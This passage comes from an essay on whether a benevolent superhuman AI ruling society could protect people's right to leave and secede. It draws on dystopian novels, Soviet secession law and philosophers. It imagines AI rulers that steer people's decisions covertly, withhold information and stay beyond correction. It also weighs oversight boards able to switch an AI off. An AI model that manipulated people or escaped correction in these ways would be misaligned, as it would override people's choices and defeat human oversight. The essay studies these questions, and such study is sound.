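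Mazie doubts that we can rely so heavily on the right to leave. He thinks people who would tolerate illiberal groups underestimate what a meaningful exit requires, while people who want to promote autonomy underestimate how much they would have to interfere to make exit meaningful. An AI could easily interfere that much, but a community that wanted to be left alone would still resent it.

Even so, a benevolent AI with ample resources could offer every young adult a year in a settlement it did not run, training in a trade they could practise there, and a return ticket that never expired. It could refuse to discuss leaving with anyone who had applied to go, and put them in touch with people who had already left. This would give them a better chance to choose than an Amish teenager has, and a far better one than Hume's peasant had.

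The AI's promise to stay silent would be the hardest to rely on. The concert hall commission shows that the AI could influence the carpenter's decision without mentioning that decision. She could ask it not to do anything it would be unwilling to tell her about afterwards, which would rule out what the machines did to Gurgeh. But she would still have to trust that it had told her everything.

### Refusing while the neighbours accept

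The AI is happy to let the retired postman live without its advice, but how much he loses by refusing it depends largely on what everyone else does. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a human doctor needs 600 patients to keep her practice open in a town of 5,000. If a fifth of the town prefer her to the machine, she has 1,000 patients and the postman can see her whenever he likes. If only a tenth do, she has 500 and closes. Nobody has forced him to do anything, but he now has to choose between the machine and having no doctor.

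He would also lose influence. If he argued at a town meeting against moving the post office, he would have to make his own case, while his opponents might bring one written by the AI. The results of Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this would put him at a serious disadvantage, even if he was right. The same would be true if he quarrelled with a neighbour over a fence or tried to sell his house. Krook expects institutions to make this worse, because they will come to prefer the machine's faster and better decisions and resist people who insist on making their own.

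Amodei fears that people who opt out will fall behind. The postman might accept that if he could go on living as he did before. But his old life included the doctor, neighbours who worked things out for themselves, and a council that wrote its own letters. The AI could pay the doctor to keep his practice open for the postman alone, but it could not bring back the rest without interfering with other people's choices.

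The Amish do much better because they refuse together, with their own elementary schools and enough neighbours to raise a barn. American law also makes refusal easier for groups, and one tax exemption is unavailable to anyone refusing alone. The Supreme Court noted in *Yoder* that Congress lets members of long-established religious groups opt out of Social Security taxes if they give up the benefits and their group provides for its dependent members.

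The court was less generous to people with purely personal reasons. The majority wrote that the Amish would have had no claim under the Constitution's protection of religion if they had simply rejected modern values, as Henry Thoreau did at Walden Pond, because his choice was "philosophical and personal rather than religious". Douglas objected to this, and the postman would have too, since he simply likes to make up his own mind.

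An AI could respect solitary refusals more fully than the court did, but it could not protect refusers from the effects of everyone else's acceptance. In *Always Say No*, Defoloce's sequel to *Friendship Is Optimal*, most people have uploaded and civilisation has nearly collapsed. According to TV Tropes, Celest-A.I. enlists a former soldier named Greg to reach people who are now willing to upload. They first refused when there were still shops, hospitals and neighbours to stay for.

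## Who guarantees the right to leave, and where it ends

Even if the carpenter can live without the AI and has made up her mind without its help, she still needs somebody to keep the border open. A husband, a church or a town council that doesn't want to lose its best roofer might try to hold her, and the AI can restrain all of them. But an AI with enough power to protect everybody's right to leave could also stop them from leaving.

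This difficulty is central to Scott Alexander's archipelago. In his essay, reprinted in Slate Star Codex Abridged, every island contributes to an army under UniGov, the central authority that flies out anyone who wants to leave. The army's only job is to crush invaders, but a paragraph later UniGov also uses it against islands that emit too much carbon. Alexander does not say who commands the army. A LessWrong reader guesses in *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex* that UniGov's legitimacy comes from controlling the military. Alexander's own answer is that the islanders are "extraordinarily patriotic" about the archipelago because it lets them stay different from each other, though he admits that this is his fantasy. Their patriotism might explain why they obey UniGov, but it would not stop UniGov from shutting its embassies.

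In *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, a blogger who likes the archipelago proposes keeping the guarantor's job small. The more a problem needs a central power, the blogger argues, the fewer other tasks that power should have. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites in Iran partly because it does not also campaign for women's rights there. The advice is sensible, but the blogger describes UniGov as having the single task of protecting exit, and Alexander gives it at least five more in one essay, each for a good reason. For example, UniGov polices what the islands do to each other, supervises how children grow up, and taxes some of the people who move away.

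### Exits that the ruler provides

In Ira Levin's novel *This Perfect Day* (1970), a computer beneath the Swiss Alps called UniComp decides where people live, what work they do and whom they marry. Monthly drugs keep them content. War and hunger have ended, and UniComp quietly kills everyone at about 62. A man named Chip, who has learned to dodge his drugs, finds islands on old museum maps that are missing from modern ones. He reaches Majorca in a boat that seemed abandoned and discovers that it was left there deliberately. UniComp steers people whom the drugs cannot control towards the islands, where they will not unsettle anyone else.

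Chip later leads an attack on UniComp, and its human programmers had expected this too. They welcome the attackers who get through and offer them luxurious lives as programmers. *Science and violence in popular fiction*, a study of four Levin novels, says that the perfect society puts even rebellion and dissent to use. The islands collect the discontented, and the attacks identify the ablest of them. The Latin American rulers Hirschman describes also got rid of critics by letting them go abroad, but those exiles, unlike the islanders, knew who had let them go.

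Levin's novel is a poor test of benevolent AI because UniComp serves a man named Wei, who admits just before he dies that he enjoys being in control. It is still a good test of an exit that the ruler controls. People on Majorca live without the drugs and under their own rules, but they don't control the route that brought them there, which stays open only as long as the programmers find it useful.

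The rulers in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) are human. They keep people happy with drugs and conditioning, and openly send misfits to islands. After a riot, Mustapha Mond, one of the ten World Controllers, exiles two misfits, Bernard Marx and Helmholtz Watson. Bernard begs to stay. Helmholtz asks for a bad climate, which he thinks will help him write, and Mond suggests the Falklands. Mond considers exile a reward because the islands are full of the most interesting people in the world. As a young physicist, he had to choose between an island and a career among the Controllers. John, who grew up on a reservation outside this society, also asks to go to the islands, but Mond refuses because he wants to continue the experiment of keeping him. Mond decides who leaves to suit himself, exiling Bernard and keeping John against their wishes.

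Neal Shusterman's *Arc of a Scythe* novels (2016–2019) come closer to benevolent AI rule. An AI called the Thunderhead governs a peaceful Earth where nobody dies of age or illness. An order of humans called scythes kills people to keep the population down, and the Thunderhead may not interfere. The fan-maintained Arc of a Scythe Wiki lists seven "charter regions", one on each continent, where the Thunderhead tries out other ways of living. In Nepal, nobody may have a job. Texas has few laws and no cameras in people's homes. Anyone may move to Texas or leave, and many people do both.

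Texas might suit the retired postman, who wants machines to leave him alone. It would do less for the carpenter, because Texans have no more control over their region's charter than people elsewhere. The Thunderhead has only stopped using some of its powers there, partly to find out whether switching off the cameras in private places makes ruling harder. It can switch the cameras back on once it has found out.

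In Shusterman's world, losing the AI's advice is a penalty. The Thunderhead marks troublemakers "unsavory" and stops speaking to them. Greyson Tolliver, a lonely boy it more or less raised, is marked unsavory for foiling an attack on two scythes. Bookishelf's *Thunderhead by Neal Shusterman*, a review of the second novel, describes him begging the Thunderhead for a sign, but a rule it wrote for itself forbids it to answer him in words. Unsavories must still queue at a government office, which the Thunderhead made inefficient on purpose because rebels need a system to despise.

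The postman gives up advice because he wants to run his own life, whereas an unsavory loses the advice and stays under the Thunderhead's rule. At the end of the second novel, a scythe sinks the island where the order's leaders sit, and the Thunderhead responds by marking everyone on Earth unsavory except Greyson. According to the Horn Book Review, Greyson is the only person who can still communicate with it when the third novel begins. Billions of people thus lose the AI's advice overnight without being asked.

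### A right in the constitution

Stalin's 1936 constitution, which appears in Michigan State University's *The Stalin Constitution*, also gave each Soviet republic the right "freely to secede". He risked little by promising this, since a republic that tried to leave would have faced his army and police. Article 72 of the 1977 constitution, which Bucknell University reproduces, repeated the right in a single sentence. For more than fifty years, no law explained how a republic could leave.

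Lithuania declared its independence on 11 March 1990, and on 3 April Moscow adopted a procedure. Michigan State University's *Law on Secession from the USSR* (1990) gives the text, which lays down these steps:

1. The republic's parliament, or a tenth of its voters by petition, calls a referendum, to take place six to nine months later.
2. Two-thirds of all eligible residents must vote to leave. Autonomous regions inside the republic vote separately and may stay in the Soviet Union.
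3. The Congress of People's Deputies in Moscow sets a transition of up to five years. Soviet law still applies, and the two sides must settle borders, debts, property and much else.
4. In the last year, a tenth of the voters can force a second referendum, which again needs two-thirds of everyone eligible.
5. The Congress votes to confirm that the process is complete, and only then is the republic independent.

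The threshold in the referendums was higher than it looks. At 75 per cent turnout, about 89 per cent of those voting would have had to choose independence. If turnout was below two-thirds, even a unanimous vote would have failed, and the republic would have had to wait ten years to try again.

*The Soviet Secession Law Is a Sham* (Treiman, 1990) examines the law clause by clause. Treiman was a California lawyer and Estonia's honorary consul, so he was hardly neutral. He argued that the undefined phrase "permanently resident" would cover Soviet soldiers, of whom Estonia reportedly had about 150,000. He objected that Moscow could order a repeat vote if it found a violation, as often as it liked, and that anyone who got tired and stayed home would in effect be voting against secession. Moscow could also change the rules during the transition, he argued, because its own laws would still apply.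 His reading of "permanently resident" is debatable, but the text of the law supports most of his other complaints.

The Baltic states ignored the law, holding that Soviet rules about leaving did not apply to them because the Soviet Union had occupied them illegally in 1940. Moscow cut off Lithuania's oil and most of its gas, and in January 1991 Soviet troops killed 14 people in Vilnius. Latvia and Estonia held their own votes on independence that March, two weeks before Mikhail Gorbachev's referendum on preserving the union. The US Helsinki Commission's *Referendum in the Soviet Union* (1991) described Gorbachev's vote as an attempt to "use democratic methods to undermine the results of democracy". The right to leave that Stalin wrote down played very little part in Moscow's recognition of Baltic independence that September, which came after a failed coup had wrecked the central government's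 authority.

### Four possible guarantors

In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), a professor of political economy admires the values in the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its AI model, Claude, but objects that Anthropic "writes it, interprets it, enforces it, and can rewrite it tomorrow". Frederick the Great of Prussia believed in religious tolerance and the abolition of torture, but no institution required his successors to keep those values. The essay is about a company's control over an AI and does not discuss leaving, but the same objection applies to an AI that promises to keep the border open and is the only judge of what it promised.

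People who would rely on the ruler's character can answer that an AI, unlike Frederick, need not die and leave its country to a nephew. An AI's character can also be steady, as when the Thunderhead keeps its rule of silence even while people it could warn are heading for disaster. But the professor points out that Anthropic could retrain Claude to believe that whatever the company does is ethical. The carpenter's right would then depend on whoever can change the AI's character. If nobody can, as when Prime Intellect locked Lawrence out, nobody can correct the AI when it goes wrong. Even a ruler whose character stayed the same might change its policy and close the border out of kindness if forty people died in the first settlement's first winter.

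Several rival AIs could watch one another. The professor cites the Greek historian Polybius, who thought the Roman constitution was stable because consuls, senate and popular assemblies could each check the others. Rivalry also protected emigrants under the Peace of Augsburg in 1555, which let German princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their lands, and let subjects who disagreed sell their property and go. Each faith had followers living under the other's princes, so each had a reason to insist on the rule.

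Rivals can also agree to keep people in. The American constitution of 1787 required free states to hand back people who had escaped from slavery in other states. Several AIs that all thought leaving was harmful might make such an agreement quickly. Even when the AIs do check each other, a division of power can protect bad people as well as good ones. The separation between the Thunderhead and the scythes is meant to keep the AI out of decisions about death, but it also leaves the AI unable to stop a corrupt faction from taking over the scythes' order.

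The settlers might instead rely on what they own. Seed, wells, a power station and a machine shop would let them survive the kind of blockade Moscow tried on Lithuania. These supplies and facilities would do little against force, though, and people in a valley can't move away as Banks argues rebels in space can. According to the professor, the English Crown kept its bargain with Parliament after 1688 partly because Parliament could withhold money, but the carpenter's settlers have nothing the AI wants. To hold off a superhuman AI determined to take them back, they would need something that could badly hurt it, and a careful ruler would hesitate to let anyone leave with that.

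An outside power can help people leave when their ruler would rather keep them. East Germans who escaped through Hungary in 1989 had somewhere to go because West Germany treated them as its own citizens. But outsiders have their own interests and limits. The United States never recognised the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states but could do little about it for fifty years, and the blogger who praises the atomic agency concedes that powerful nations can ignore it. If one AI governs the whole planet, there is no outside power to ask for help.

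People could try to create a guarantor. The professor suggests that Anthropic set up an external board of five to seven members who could delay the release of a model by 90 days, and thinks the company should be unable to fire whoever enforces its commitments. A board like this might have to approve any change to the border rules. The hard part is giving it real power over the AI. The AI can ignore a board that can only publish objections, but if the board can switch the AI off, its members can demand other things in return for not doing so, and the carpenter would need protection from them.

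### Weapons, children and the river

So far the carpenter has wanted only to build roofs and vote, but other people might leave to do things that no ruler should permit. In 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets members leave on three months' notice, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb. Even careful settlers could be dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 1,000 settlements and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of accidentally releasing an engineered disease. A release would then happen about once every ten years on average, and most of the victims would be people who never left home.

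This is a much better reason for interfering than the carpenter's own good, because the people at risk have not agreed to it. But it justifies inspecting laboratories more readily than closing the border. Contact's supervision of people who leave the Culture has a similar purpose, as does the ban on weapons in every sector of Tegmark's dictatorship. How far the settlers remain under the AI depends on what it inspects. Checking only freezers and fermenters would leave them free to vote, pray and teach as they please, whereas recording every conversation to catch mentions of anthrax would keep them largely under the AI's control.

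Leavers may also harm each other. If the settlement locks up a man who wants to go back, it denies him the right that its founders used, and most people who value that right would want the AI to fetch him. Protecting children is harder because the AI's idea of neglect may be very demanding. Alexander has UniGov enforce strict laws on child-rearing everywhere, and nobody sensible would let a settlement starve its children. But in rich countries today, between about two and six babies in every thousand die before their first birthday. If the AI's hospitals lose almost none, then by its standard the best human doctors are failing children, and it could refuse to let any parent take a baby to the valley. Few of the settlers would go on those terms. To keep leaving a real option, the AI would have to judge settlers by what competent human parents and doctors can do. It would also have to accept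 the deaths of some children it could have saved, which many kind people, and presumably a kind machine, would find hard.

If the settlers dam the valley's river, towns downstream go dry, so the AI or somebody else must also divide the water. Alexander raises another kind of debt, which people owe if they grow up on an island with good schools and high taxes and leave as soon as the taxes fall due. He would have UniGov charge them extra. He sees that a woman should not have to pay a community that oppressed her, and suggests that the money could go to UniGov. In 1972 the Soviet Union demanded several years' wages from emigrants with degrees to cover their education. Many of them were Jews who wanted to go to Israel. An AI that teaches children at almost no cost would have little to reclaim, but the river's water would still be limited.

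### Leaving without a grievance

The carpenter's group would leave with land, and philosophers disagree about when a group may do that. The American philosopher Allen Buchanan, in *Theories of Secession* (1997), defends what he calls a remedial right. On his view, a group may secede only as a last resort against serious injustice, for example if the state violates the members' basic human rights or unjustly seized territory the group used to govern. He compares this with John Locke's right of revolution, which people acquire only when their government mistreats them.

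The Baltic states had a strong claim of this kind, but the carpenter seems to have none, because the AI has seized nothing and mistreats nobody. She might argue that denying people a final say is itself an injustice. Buchanan's 2004 book gives her some support by making minimal democracy a condition of a legitimate state. He also accepts that a constitution or an agreement may grant a right to secede without any injustice. So the AI could let her group go, but if it is just in every other respect, she may not be able to demand it.

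On a rival view, any majority may leave with its territory if it can do so without serious harm to others. The philosopher Harry Beran defended a version of this in 1984, arguing that a liberal society should rest on its members' consent. The carpenter would then need to win a vote but would not need a grievance. Suppose 1,000 people already live in the valley and 601 of them vote to go. The other 399 would live under a government they voted against, with worse hospitals. Beran would let them secede in turn if they live close enough together, and the valley could end up as a patchwork of farms under different rulers. Treiman mocked the Soviet law because it threatened to produce a "Baltic Swiss cheese" in this way. The carpenter's group avoids the problem by settling on empty land, but only until the settlers have grown-up children who disagree with them.

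Buchanan objects to the majority view mainly because of the incentives it gives states. If any region could leave when it liked, a government would have a reason to keep its regions weak and stop them from developing their own institutions. A rich region could also get its way by threatening to leave whenever it lost a vote. These objections are serious in a country that depends on its richest region's taxes, but they have much less force against an AI that grows its own food, because it gains nothing by keeping the valley poor and no valley can blackmail it. A more generous right to secede may therefore be safer under such an AI than among human states.

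The remedial view also requires someone to decide whether an injustice has occurred. Buchanan looks to international institutions for this. But an AI that governed the whole planet would have to judge complaints against itself.

### How an exception for safety grows

Even Beran, who supported a right to secede, allowed a state to refuse in some circumstances, including when the group was too small to run a state, when its territory would become an enclave inside the old state, or when the old state needed the land for its defence, economy or culture. The carpenter's group has 601 adults in a valley surrounded by the AI's land, so the AI could refuse on the first two grounds, even without considering the river.

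Each clause of the Soviet law also looks reasonable on its own. Minorities inside a seceding republic may well need protection, shared railways and debts need dividing, and a decision of that size deserves a second look. But together they make it hard to leave. If a group with a good case had a 70 per cent chance of clearing each of five independent hurdles, only about one such group in six would clear them all. Even then, the Soviet law left the final decision to Moscow.

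A superhuman AI could honestly add hurdles to leaving, because it can foresee more harms than a ministry can. It might predict that the settlers' grandchildren have a tiny chance of building a dangerous machine, or that the valley will slightly raise the risk of an epidemic. It would also know that the carpenter's sister will miss her. If every harm to others counts, nobody with a loving family can leave. So the exception has to be limited to a few named kinds of harm, such as violence, contagious disease and poisoned water. The AI also has to ignore risks no larger than those it lets people take at home. It would be penalizing the carpenter for leaving if it let her sister keep a laboratory in her shed but forbade the carpenter to have one.

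A charter could also reverse the Soviet default. Under the 1990 law, a republic stayed in the union unless the Congress confirmed its departure. Under the charter, settlers could be free to leave after a year unless the AI proved one of the listed dangers to a panel of people it had not chosen. Even then, the AI would have to try to deal with the danger in other ways before it could restrict departures. For instance, it could take away a settler's virus samples and let him leave without them.

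But sometimes the AI's proof might be the method for making the disease, and the AI would be right to withhold it from the panel. The panel would then have to trust the AI or let the settlers go without knowing what they could do.
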